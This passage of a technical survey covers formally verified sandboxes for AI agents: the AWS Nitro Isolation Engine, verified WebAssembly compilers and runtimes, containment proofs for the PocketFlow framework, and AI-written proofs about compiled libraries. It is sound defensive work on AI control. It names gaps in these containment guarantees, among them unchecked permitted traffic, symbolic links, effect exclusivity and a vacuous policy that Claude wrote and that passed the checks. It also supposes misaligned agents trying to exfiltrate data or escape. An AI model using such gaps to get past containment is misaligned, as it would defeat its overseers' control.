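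Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness as covering "all operations". Chong, Dockins and colleagues were more specific in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. They listed the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility hypercalls and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when, for example, a guest uses an address with no page mapped to it. They had not yet covered PCI device management or the virtual interrupt controller. PCI is the standard connection for network cards and most accelerators, and an interrupt controller delivers the signals that devices use to interrupt a processor.

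The proofs cover part of the Nitro Isolation Engine, which is itself one part of the hypervisor, so AWS somewhat overstates their scope when it calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". The proofs cover the operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines, including the memory mapping that keeps those machines apart. That is probably the most valuable part to have proved for a customer worried about other virtual machines on the same server.

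The proofs are about Rust source code, so they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Leaks through the timing of shared hardware are a separate problem. Amazon also tests whether the real system conforms to its specifications, some of which Isabelle can turn into runnable programs. Customers need to know that a server runs the code that Amazon verified. Saidi said that since Graviton4, AWS has checked that each processor is a genuine production chip running the expected firmware.

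Outsiders can examine less of the engine than they can of seL4, whose code and proofs are public. AWS has released AutoCorrode, its general tools for proving properties of Rust programs, and a tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming-languages conference, included exercises based on the engine. But in June 2026, AWS was still planning to show the engine's source code and proofs to third parties. Until outsiders can run the proof checker and read the specification, especially the list of permitted disclosures, they have to rely on AWS's claims about the result.

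The engine's effect on speed is also unclear. According to InfoQ, the software company Honeycomb got 36 per cent more work from each core on the new chip than on Graviton4. Any slowdown from the engine was therefore too small to cancel the chip's gains, but such comparisons do not show how large it was.

### AI's small part, and earlier verified hypervisors

AI seems to have contributed little to this work. Saidi described software engineers and scientists working out the specification together from the start of the project. According to Amazon Science, the Isabelle proof used conventional automation, some built into Isabelle and some written by the team. Neither its account nor Mulligan's announcement mentions language models writing proofs.

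AI could probably do much more of this now. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs about the Arm machine code of a software library from the messaging service Signal. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, especially across proof languages, but the result suggests that AI could help extend Amazon's proofs to device management, and perhaps from the Rust source to the compiled program. People would still have to choose a design that makes such proofs possible, as Amazon did when it split off the engine.

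Researchers at Columbia University split a hypervisor in this way before Amazon did. In 2021, they verified SeKVM, a modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes the changes to KVM as small and the result as a proof that virtual machines are isolated from one another. The design puts the protection of guests in a small core and leaves the rest of the hypervisor untrusted, and the proof allows for several processor cores. Android's pKVM makes a similar split on phones, where it protects virtual machines from the main Linux kernel. Researchers have written a precise specification of pKVM and tested the running code against it, which falls short of a proof. Mulligan acknowledges SeKVM and seL4 as inspirations. Amazon's main contribution is putting a verified core into a large commercial service and continuing to extend the proof while customers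 use it.

### What it offers an AI laboratory

The engine is most useful to a laboratory for running the commands and programs an agent produces, which usually need only ordinary processors. If each agent has its own virtual machine on a Graviton5 server, the proofs cover the separation between that machine and the others on the server. Under the proofs' assumptions, this separation should hold even if the agent takes over its machine's operating system. For the operations the proofs cover, it should also hold if the larger hypervisor is compromised.

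The laboratory has to put its own boundaries between virtual machines, where the engine enforces isolation. If it runs a hundred agents in containers inside one virtual machine, the engine does not isolate them from each other. AWS also rents whole servers on which customers can install their own hypervisor, and the isolation between virtual machines then depends on that hypervisor.

The confidentiality theorem is also less useful for containing a model than for protecting a customer's secrets. It guarantees that others cannot learn what a guest holds, apart from what the guest is allowed to disclose. An ordinary customer has good reason to disclose little, but a misaligned agent might want to send out as much as it could. The engine does not check the content of permitted traffic, so the network rules must still do that.

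Laboratories that use Intel or AMD processors get no benefit from these proofs. The engine is available only with Graviton5, and the proofs include a detailed model of that processor. Moving the engine to another type of processor would require a new hardware model and new proofs for the hardware-dependent code.

For the accelerators that run large models, AWS offers other assurances. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the company said that its employees had no way to access data that customers send to accelerators, including GPUs and AWS's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) makes a similar claim about confidentiality on accelerators and cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that supported AWS's claims about the Nitro System. This evidence is useful to a laboratory worried that someone at its cloud provider might steal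 its weights. But it concerns the system's design, and the statement and the review predate the engine, so it does not extend the engine's proofs to accelerators.

A laboratory with its own data centres cannot install Amazon's engine, but it could copy the approach and use AutoCorrode. The laboratory would need a small component that controls memory, a larger hypervisor with no direct access to guests, and a proof that holds even if requests are hostile. For machines that hold model weights, the most valuable addition would be a proof about the code that controls which memory each accelerator can reach. Neither seL4's proofs nor the coverage listed by Chong and colleagues includes that code.

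## WebAssembly and PocketFlow: sandboxes proved against any program or action

A virtual machine encloses an agent's whole working environment, but its operator may also want a tighter boundary around a single program the agent has written, or around each action it requests. WebAssembly sandboxes confine programs, and agent frameworks such as PocketFlow confine actions. For both, researchers have proved results that hold for every possible program or action, so the proofs don't depend on the model's goals or capabilities.

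### How WebAssembly confines a program

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that compilers can produce from C, Rust, Go and many other languages. Its designers meant it for web pages, but companies such as Fastly and Cloudflare also use it to run many customers' programs side by side on one server. Each Wasm program has a linear memory, a row of bytes numbered from 0. Its instructions can refer to positions in that row but not to any other address in the machine. The program also starts with no access to files or the network. It has to import every function it uses to reach anything outside itself, and whoever runs the program decides which functions to supply.

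The processor does not enforce these rules, so the isolation depends on the compiler that translates Wasm into machine code. Johnson, Thien and colleagues, in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"), describe how Lucet, the compiler that Fastly used in 2021, gives each program 8 gigabytes of addresses. The program's memory lies in the lower 4 gigabytes, and any access to the upper 4 stops the program. To find a byte of memory, the compiled code adds two numbers to the address where the memory begins:

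address = *base* + *x* + *y*, where *x* < 2³² and *y* < 2³²

Since 2³² bytes is 4 gigabytes, the result is always less than 8 gigabytes above the base and never falls in another program's memory. This reasoning fails if the compiler leaves out the check that keeps *x* below 2³². Such mistakes are easy to make, because compilers speed programs up by moving checks and deleting those that look redundant.

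### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is to prove the compiler. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, present vWasm, a compiler from Wasm to x86-64 code with a proof in the verification language F*. Most compiler proofs show that the compiled program does the same thing as the original. The vWasm theorem is about confinement only. Whatever program goes in, even a malicious one, the code *c* that comes out satisfies this condition from any acceptable starting state *s*:

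for every *n*, ok(run(*c*, *s*, *n*))

Here run(*c*, *s*, *n*) is the state of the machine after *n* steps, and "ok" becomes false as soon as the program touches memory outside its sandbox.

This choice of theorem saved a great deal of work because only one stage of the compiler needs a proof. The earlier stages can translate and optimize the program in any way, because the verified stage then makes every memory access safe, usually by shortening the address so that it falls inside the sandbox. If the sandbox had only 16 bytes, for example, this stage would keep the last four binary digits of each address, so a request for position 21 (10101) would go to position 5 (0101). A faulty program may still corrupt its own data, but it cannot reach data outside the sandbox.

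vWasm took about two person-years. The verified stage slows programs by only 0.2 per cent, but vWasm's code still runs 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than code from other Wasm compilers, because the unverified stages do little optimization. Better optimization would not require any new proofs. The trusted base includes F* and its solver, the mathematical model of the processor, and the tools that turn the compiler's output into machine code. Bosamiya and his co-authors left side channels and denial of service out of scope.

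They also built an alternative, rWasm, in one person-month. It translates Wasm into Rust without any "unsafe" sections, so the Rust compiler enforces the sandbox boundary. The resulting code runs nearly as fast as code from most leading Wasm compilers. But the trusted base then includes the whole Rust compiler, a large program that has not been proved correct.

A company that already has a fast compiler may prefer to keep it and check what it produces. Johnson, Thien and their co-authors wrote VeriWasm to do this for Lucet. VeriWasm reads the compiled program and labels each register (a storage slot in the processor) as the base of the memory, a number below 2³² or unknown. It accepts a memory access only if the address is the base plus numbers below 2³². After a call to another function, it treats every register as unknown again. Similar rules cover the program's stack, its global variables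 and the places it can jump to. The theorem is:

if verify(*p*) = safe, then *p* never gets stuck

A program gets stuck, in this sense, if its next step would break the isolation. The check happens before the program runs, so it adds no run-time overhead. VeriWasm accepted all 119 programs in the main test, including 103 that Fastly's customers were using, and took a median of 1.7 seconds per program.

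The proof, written in Coq (now called Rocq), exposed several missing checks in early versions of the tool. But it covers a mathematical version of the analysis, not the working tool, which is about 3,000 lines of Rust and relies on an unverified program to decode machine instructions. Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm later missed a serious bug in Lucet because VeriWasm's specification misrepresented how the processor treats signed numbers.

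Checking is much easier if the sandbox's designers plan for it. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, verified the checker for Lightweight Fault Isolation, which confines ordinary Arm machine code instead of Wasm. The checker only tests whether every instruction in a program is on a list of permitted instructions. One register always holds the base of the program's 4-gigabyte region, and no permitted instruction can change it. Memory accesses go mainly through a second register. A permitted instruction can set that register only by joining the upper half of the base to the lower half of another number, which always gives an address inside the region.

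To prove that this works, Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote an invariant, *I*, describing what the important registers may contain. They then had to show, for each permitted instruction, that if *I* holds beforehand, no access outside the region succeeds, and afterwards either the program has stopped or *I* still holds. Every Arm instruction is 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. The researchers went through them all and had a solver check each permitted one. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of two versions of the system. For each proof, they wrote only about 20 lines by hand, to state the invariant. They found no bugs in the checker but did find gaps in the system's written specification.

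### The functions that lead outside

To be useful, a sandboxed program must do more than change its own memory. To read a file, for example, it calls a function in the runtime, the software that manages the sandbox, and the runtime calls the operating system. None of the proofs above covers the runtime. The proofs for WaVe, a verified runtime from 2023, cover the 45 functions in Wasm's standard system interface.

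In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues use the example of deleting a folder to show what a runtime must get right. The runtime must confirm that the folder's name lies within the program's memory. It must then work out which folder the name leads to, following any symbolic links (file names that point to other places), and confirm that this folder is inside the one assigned to the program. Developers of other runtimes wrote such checks separately for each function and sometimes forgot one. WaVe has a single policy, and an automatic verifier called Prusti rejects the runtime's code if any function could call the operating system without satisfying that policy.

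The policy guarantees that the runtime touches only the sandbox's memory on the program's behalf, opens only files within the assigned folder, and connects only to network addresses on an approved list. The runtime has about 7,300 lines, but people need to trust only the 43 that state the policy, the 567 that describe what the operating system's functions do, and the verifier. It ran about as fast as Wasmtime, a widely used unverified runtime, and often faster. The proof assumes that each sandbox runs one thread at a time and that the assigned folder contains no special files that would let a program reach other parts of the system.

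An operator who combined WaVe with vWasm would have proofs about both the memory boundary and the functions that cross it. That would be a strong sandbox for an agent that only needs to run calculations on a folder of data. However, these are research prototypes. PLSysSec's *WaVe* repository had no updates from October 2023 until at least April 2025. VeriWasm works only with Lucet, but by 2023 Fastly was running Wasmtime in production.

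### Wasm verification in 2026

Researchers have been verifying part of Cranelift, the compiler that Wasmtime uses. *CLIR* (2026), a paper on testing Cranelift with generated programs, describes how the compiler chooses machine instructions by applying rules written in a small special-purpose language. A solver can check these rules one at a time. Suppose a rule replaced division by 2 with a faster operation that shifts a number's bits one place to the right and keeps its sign. For 6, both give 3. For −1, Wasm's division rounds towards zero and gives 0, but the shift gives −1. The solver would return −1 as a counterexample.

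VanHattum and Pardeshi introduced a tool for this, Crocus, in 2024 and used it on the rules for whole-number operations on 64-bit Arm processors. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one of them rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and found two new ones. In 2025, McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues presented Arrival, which covers nearly all the Arm rules that Wasm programs can trigger (*Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*). Both tools check the compiler's rules in advance, so they add no work at run time.

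Arrival was not yet part of Cranelift in January 2026, when one of Cranelift's developers wrote in a Bytecode Alliance (2026) discussion that the researchers wanted to add it "soon-ish". Choosing instructions is also only one stage of the compiler, so a mistake in another stage could still break the sandbox. Cranelift is therefore only partly verified, and testing still matters for the rest.

AI could change this quickly. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and verified in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. The engine compiles parts of a JavaScript program as the program runs, guessing from earlier steps what kinds of data will come next. An undetected wrong guess can corrupt memory, which makes such engines a frequent source of security flaws. The agents proved in Lean that the engine never crashes, whatever program it receives. The theorem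 covers the finished executables and all the machine code they generate, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proof has about 485,000 lines of Lean. vWasm, which has a simpler theorem, took about two person-years of human work.

A program can do harm without crashing. SafeJIT's theorem permits any well-formed request to the operating system, so containing a program would require a policy like WaVe's as well. The engine also supports only part of JavaScript.

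The proof also missed two bugs at first, because the mathematical model of the computer was inaccurate. It left out the processor's cache of recent instructions, and it wrongly limited the range of addresses where the operating system could place memory. An agent based on a different AI model spotted both errors within minutes when asked to review the assumptions. After the agents corrected the mathematical model, the proof failed at the code that needed fixing. Even so, the project suggests that it is now feasible to build a small Wasm compiler and runtime with a proof about the finished executable. Cranelift would be harder, because its developers did not design it for proof and keep changing it.

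### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Agent frameworks, rather than code sandboxes, control which documents an agent may consult and which tools it may use. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) propose proving that a framework enforces its policy whatever the model outputs. They applied the idea to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow agent is a set of steps joined by labelled arrows. Each step returns a label when it ends, and the framework follows the matching arrow to the next step.

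The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. It assumes only that the procedure returns a value of type Action, which lists the four kinds of request the framework accepts. The proof must therefore hold for every possible request, whether it comes from a helpful model, a hostile one or a random number generator. Computer scientists call this approach havoc semantics.

The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read only files under one folder, call only tools on an approved list and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

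### The theorem and its two assumptions

Moon and Varshney describe a framework by its states, the actions it receives and the events it produces. An event is something that crosses the boundary, such as reading a file. If the framework refuses an action, it produces an event with no effect. Write

*s* —*a*/*e*→ *s*′

for a step in which the framework is in state *s*, receives action *a*, produces event *e* and moves to state *s*′. A policy is a condition on *s*, *a*, *e* and *s*′ that every step must meet.

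The theorem links two systems. One is an abstract model of what the framework may do, with a policy *P*. The other is a detailed model of the framework itself, with a policy *Q*. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **Abstract safety.** Every step of the abstract model satisfies *P*, whatever actions arrive.
- **Refinement.** The two systems start in corresponding states. Whenever states *m* and *s* correspond and the framework takes a step *s* —*a*/*e*→ *s*′, the abstract model can take a step *m* —*a*/*f*→ *m*′ with the same action, where *f* corresponds to *e* and *m*′ to *s*′. For any such pair of steps, if *P*(*m*, *a*, *f*, *m*′) holds, then *Q*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) holds.

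It follows that for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, each step *i* of the framework satisfies:

*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁)

As with seL4, refinement gives every run of the framework a matching abstract run. Every step of the abstract run satisfies *P*, so every step of the framework satisfies *Q*.

The general theorem assumes both of these and could apply to any framework. The researchers proved them for PocketFlow in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks most proof steps automatically.

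### An example with one folder

PocketFlow's policy limits which files an agent can read, but the same method would work for writing. Suppose an agent may write only to the folder /work:

```
step(action):
    if action is Write(path, text) and path is inside /work:
        write text to path       event: wrote(path)
    otherwise:
        do nothing               event: none
```

The policy for both systems requires the event to be either "none" or wrote(*p*) for some path *p* inside /work. The abstract model keeps only a list of the paths written so far. When it receives Write(*p*, *text*) and *p* is inside /work, it may add *p* to the list, producing the event wrote(*p*). Otherwise it does nothing.

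Abstract safety follows immediately because the abstract model produces wrote(*p*) only for a path inside /work. To prove refinement, let an abstract state correspond to a framework state when the abstract list contains exactly the paths that the framework has written. Both start with no paths. If the agent requests a write to /work/notes.txt, the framework writes the file and the abstract model can add the same path. If the agent requests a write to /home/keys.txt, both do nothing. The events are identical in each case, so the policy carries over to the framework for any number of requests in any order.

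If the programmer had forgotten the test for /work, the framework could produce the event wrote(/home/keys.txt). The abstract model would have no matching step, so Dafny would reject the proof.

The PocketFlow proof is weak in how it defines "inside /work". Its policy for reading files requires only that the text of the path begin with the name of the permitted folder, but the operating system may follow a symbolic link from that path to a file in another folder. The theorem covers only file names, so an operator can't rely on it to know which files the agent can read. WaVe's specification takes symbolic links into account.

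### Language models that write the specification

Most of the work in such a project usually goes into writing the abstract model, the policy and the proof. Moon and Varshney gave it to a pipeline of language models, which itself runs on PocketFlow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 does the writing. The pipeline has seven phases:

1. Map the agent's steps and list what the proof must show about each arrow.
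2. Write down the types and rules that each step must follow.
3. Write the policy, the abstract model and the correspondence between the two systems.
4. Put the result through three quality gates.
5. Run Dafny on the full proof.
6. If Dafny rejects it, classify the failure.
7. Repair the proof and return to the gates.

The pipeline withholds the framework's code from the model that writes the safety property, because a model with access to the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does. Any program satisfies a description of itself, so the proof would be worthless. The model instead works from the interface and a general template for the policy. A later phase has access to the code but cannot weaken the property.

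Moon and Varshney express the barrier as a formula in which the property contains no information about the code beyond what the interface, the template and the model's weights provide. This holds for the inputs the model receives from the pipeline. But PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so a model may have learned its code in training. The formula does not exclude that knowledge because it takes the weights as given.

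The three gates look for other faults:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the files and find that their types match, within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline removes nearly all the content of the proof. Dafny must reject this empty version, because a specification that passes without a proof demands nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model puts a plausible mistake into the proof, and Dafny must reject that too.

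The researchers tried the pipeline with and without the barrier on each of two agents, one that read files and one that looked up documents to answer questions. All four runs passed every gate and ended in a complete proof. Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to verify each route through an agent. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which is little work compared with the person-years that earlier proofs took. The runs without the barrier used 25 to 56 per cent more tokens, because the model also had to read the code.

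For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification picked up a few details from the code, but it was not a mere description of the code. The document agent gave a more interesting result. The policy template had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. Behind the barrier, Claude recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list became a rule about documents. With access to the code, Claude treated documents and tool calls as different things and left the list of tool calls empty. The safety rule was then:

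for every *t* in the list of tool calls, *t* is on the approved list

This is true of an empty list no matter which documents the agent reads, so the rule no longer restricted anything. The specification still passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted the proof.

The gates missed this because they damage the proof and check whether Dafny rejects it, but don't test whether each safety rule applies to anything the agent can do. Moon and Varshney propose a further check for that. The test included only two agents, too few to show how often the problem would arise in practice. An operator using the pipeline now would need a person to compare each rule with what the agent can actually do.

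### How universal the guarantee is

Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strength of their guarantees. They describe the guarantees from sandboxing as "empirical" and reserve "universal" for containment verification. "Empirical" fits common sandboxes such as Docker, but it understates the guarantees of verified ones. The proofs about seL4, vWasm and WaVe also cover everything an untrusted program might try.

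"Universal" here means every value of the type Action, so the narrower that type is, the more useful the guarantee. If the permitted actions include running any command, the theorem reveals almost nothing about what the agent can do, as the researchers acknowledge. Coding agents usually need that action. PocketFlow's rule about tools has the same limit, because it checks that a tool is on the approved list but does not restrict what the tool does.

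The guarantee also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which requires every outside effect available to the agent to pass through the typed interface and appear as an event in the formal model. They do not prove that this condition holds. The theorem does not cover the language runtime, the operating-system kernel, the sandbox, the hardware, the code that turns the language model's text into an Action, or any direct access the agent has to files or the network. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox to limit the damage from failures at these lower levels.

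The proof applies to the pipeline's Dafny version of the framework's central loop, so a company that installed the original PocketFlow would not get the guarantee. Dafny's compiler, which is part of the trusted base, translates this version into Python. The researchers tested that Python code with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is correct for the typed interface, and it is an advantage over methods that depend on the model's training or on reading its reasoning. But a more capable model might find effects outside the interface that the specification left out and that a weaker model would miss, so it becomes more important that effect exclusivity is true.

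PocketFlow is a very easy case, with about 100 lines of code and four kinds of action. The researchers name LangChain, a much larger framework, as a possible next target and leave open whether the method will scale to interfaces with dozens of actions. Each extra action adds cases to the proof, but AI can probably handle them. Finding every way a large framework and its add-ons can affect the outside world looks harder, and a proof checker cannot help with any that are missing from the model.

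Wasm could reduce this problem because a Wasm program can reach the outside only through the functions it imports. An operator could run the agent's code in a verified Wasm sandbox and supply a single function, which submits actions to the verified framework. The sandbox proof would then support effect exclusivity for that code, and the framework proof would cover what happens to each action. The approved tools would still run outside the sandbox, so each would need its own proof or sandbox.

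## Claude's proofs about 123 compiled open-source libraries

The tools an agent can use, and the filters and servers between it and the outside world, contain a lot of ordinary open-source code. Much of it is written in C, and its developers didn't design it to be proved correct. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem showed that AI can verify such code without first rewriting it in a safer language like Rust. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled programs from 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

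### From fuzz tests to theorems

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alters them to make more. Each fuzz test is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of a library. The test fails if the program crashes, makes a memory error or violates an assertion, a condition the developers wrote into the code because they expect it always to hold.

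People usually have to write a specification before they can prove anything, but a fuzz test already contains one: it should never fail, whatever bytes it receives. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test, together with the library code it uses, into a program for RISC-V, an open processor design. They then turned the expectation into a formal statement about the compiled program. In simplified form, it is:

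for every input *d* under 64 MB, run(*d*) ends in a normal exit

Here run(*d*) is everything the program does, instruction by instruction, when it starts with input *d*. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepted them for 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

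An invented example shows how an attempted proof can expose a bug that fuzzing misses. Suppose a library reads an image whose header gives a width *w* and a height *h*, and the library reserves *w* × *h* bytes for the pixels. If it calculates the product as a 32-bit number, it keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². An image that claims to be 65,536 pixels wide and 65,536 high has exactly 2³² pixels, so the library reserves no memory at all and then writes pixels outside the space it owns. A fuzzer might run for years without trying such a pair of numbers. To prove the test safe, Claude would have to show that every write falls inside the reserved block, which depends on

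*w* × *h* < 2³²

Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof fails. Claude could add a check that rejects larger images and then prove the corrected program. That proof would need the invariant that *j* < *w* × *h* whenever the loop is about to write pixel *j*, counting from 0. The loop stops when *j* reaches *w* × *h*, and with the check, the block has that many bytes, so every write lands inside it.

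Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the corrected version. Users benefit only once maintainers accept the correction and users install it.

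Claude did not succeed with every test. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of programs Claude could not prove, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. The 239 tests are the successes, so they are not a random sample of open-source software.

### Trading the compiler for a model of the machine

A proof about compiled code does not depend on the compiler being correct. Suppose somebody has proved the source code correct for a function that returns item *i* of an array of length *n*, where *i* is a 64-bit number that is never negative. RISC-V has two instructions that could test whether *i* < *n*. The instruction `bltu` treats both numbers as never negative, while `blt` treats any number from 2⁶³ upwards as negative. If a faulty compiler used `blt`, an index of 2⁶⁴ − 1 would count as −1 and pass the test, and the program would read the memory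 just before the array. The proof about the source code would still be valid, but an attempt to prove the compiled program correct would fail at the `blt` instruction.

There are other ways to deal with the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. seL4's toolchain instead compares each compiled kernel with its source. zkSecurity, a security firm, describes a project that avoids compilers by having AI agents write RISC-V assembly, a readable form of machine code, and prove it correct in Lean. But most existing software didn't come from a verified compiler, and nobody is going to rewrite it all in assembly. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) argues for proving the compiled program directly because this works for many compilers and programming languages, and for handwritten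 machine code.

People have to trust two mathematical models instead of the compiler. One describes what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. The other describes how Linux loads a program, how much memory it provides and how it answers the program's requests. The second model is easy to get wrong. For example, when a program asks Linux to read 1,000 bytes, Linux may return only 400. If the model always returned 1,000, a program could be proved correct even though it goes on to use 600 bytes it never received.

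Trusting the models is still better than trusting a compiler for each language. A machine instruction has a much simpler meaning than a line of C, and researchers can test the models against real machines. Leip also points out that the models only have to be built once, because every later proof can use them. However, a mistake in a model would affect all those proofs at once. Such a mistake has already happened in the SafeJIT project, whose proof missed two bugs because its model of the computer was wrong.

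Most users of the 123 libraries still have to trust a compiler. As Leip notes, Anthropic acknowledges that people mostly run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. They also usually link them dynamically to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which the program then loads when it starts. Claude's proofs are about RISC-V programs with a simpler C library, musl, built in. A company that compiles the same source code for x86 gets a different program, produced by a compiler that the proofs do not cover. The proofs are good evidence that the source code is free of the bugs they rule out, but they do not prove anything about the program the company runs.

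### How long the proofs are and what they cost

Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). That averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 tests. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

The total is about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, but that ratio overstates the difference in achievement. The seL4 proof shows that a kernel does everything its specification requires, and people had to invent both the specification and invariants about the whole system. A proof that a program never crashes also needs invariants, but mostly local ones about lengths, addresses and loops. Many of the test programs probably share code too, since there are about two for each library and all of them contain parts of musl.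 Claude also had no particular reason to keep its proofs short, because a program checks them and no person needs to read them.

Time is a better measure. According to EconoTimes, the project took a few weeks, whereas verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because it leaves out how many people worked on the project and how much computing it used, and because Anthropic and Theorem could use proof tools that the seL4 team lacked. But no plausible correction would close the gap. For simple properties of existing code, the labour of writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle.

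Keeping the proofs up to date could be a bigger problem. Changing the compiler doesn't affect a proof about source code, but changing even the compiler's settings can move every instruction to a new address, which may break a proof about machine code. An AI company that updates its infrastructure every week would need new proofs every week. The seL4 team found that even a small change to the code can require a lot of new proof work. Machine-code proofs are therefore practical for such a company only if AI can repair them with little help, in hours or days.

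### A compression standard and a Python interpreter

In two cases, Anthropic's project also covered more than crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a format for compressed data, conforms to the format's published standard, RFC 1950.

This is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. A program that always returned an empty file would never crash, but it would not conform to the standard. Nor would a program that ignored the standard's checksum, a number at the end of the data that reveals damage. The checksum has two parts, *A* and *B*, which start at 1 and 0. For each byte *x* of the original data, the program calculates:

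*A* ← (*A* + *x*) mod 65,521

*B* ← (*B* + *A*) mod 65,521

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. For the bytes 97 and 98, *A* goes from 1 to 98 to 196, and *B* goes from 0 to 98 to 294. Swapping the two bytes leaves the final *A* at 196 but changes the final *B* to 295, so a program that conforms to the standard reports an error. A fuzz test that checks only for crashes would not detect that this check was missing.

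Every container on a machine shares the kernel, so a mistake in the kernel's copy of zlib could matter more for containment than the same mistake in an ordinary application. The result also suggests that AI could find specifications for many other parts of the kernel in the published standards they implement, such as those for network protocols. Somebody still has to translate the standard's English into formal language, and a mistranslation would lead to a proof of the wrong property. zlib is also a tiny part of the kernel, and most of the rest implements no published standard.

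The second result is an interpreter for part of the Python programming language. An interpreter carries out a program's commands without first translating the whole program into machine code. Claude's interpreter is written in Rust, and a proof in Verus shows that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual Python interpreter, behaves. OpenNET reports that it also agreed with CPython on 99.95 per cent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

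Python has no official mathematical definition, so the proof can only show that the interpreter matches a description somebody wrote for the purpose. The random programs test whether that description matches the real Python, and they found a small number of differences that the proof alone could not have found. Such testing is a sensible way to check any specification of an existing system.

A verified interpreter could be very useful for running code that a model writes. Models often write short Python programs to do calculations or sort through data, and operators usually run them with CPython inside a container. CPython is a large C program that gives Python code access to files, the network and, through one of its standard modules, arbitrary addresses in its own memory. An interpreter that faithfully reproduced all of this access would not sandbox the model's code.

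A verified Python interpreter would work as a sandbox by leaving out part of the language. If its version of Python has no command for opening a file or a network connection, and the proof shows that the interpreter does only what the language describes, then no program the model writes can open either. The operator would give the program its data and collect the result. This resembles a WebAssembly program with no imported functions, except that the model could write in a language it already uses constantly.

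Such a sandbox would have a larger trusted base than the RISC-V proofs, because Verus works on Rust source code and its guarantee depends on the Rust compiler. It would also exclude popular Python packages such as NumPy, which contain compiled C code. Some agents could work without these packages, but not a coding agent that has to install packages and run a project's own tests.

### Signal on Arm and a Linux program on x86

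In the weeks after Anthropic's announcement, two other groups published proofs about machine code for processors in common use. One was Google DeepMind, whose AlphaProof Code agents worked on the software that encrypts messages in Signal. The other was the security firm Zellic, with its partner V12.

| Project | What was proved | Program | Processor | Proof language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | It exits normally on every input under 64 MB | 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries | RISC-V | Rocq |
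| Google DeepMind | It has the security properties that experts specified | A small program built on Signal's library | Arm | Lean |
| Zellic and V12 | If it gets through its start-up code, it ends in a specified way | A Linux program with glibc built in | x86 | Lean |

DeepMind's result has the most ambitious specification of the three. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes it as covering Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. No fuzz test could supply such a specification, so human experts decided what to prove and the agents wrote the proofs. *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1 per cent of the codebase.

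The announcement describes the proof as more than three million lines long, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million, presumably because the two count different parts of the work. EconoTimes also reports that the proof covers one-to-one sessions and messages in a small test program, not Signal's whole library.

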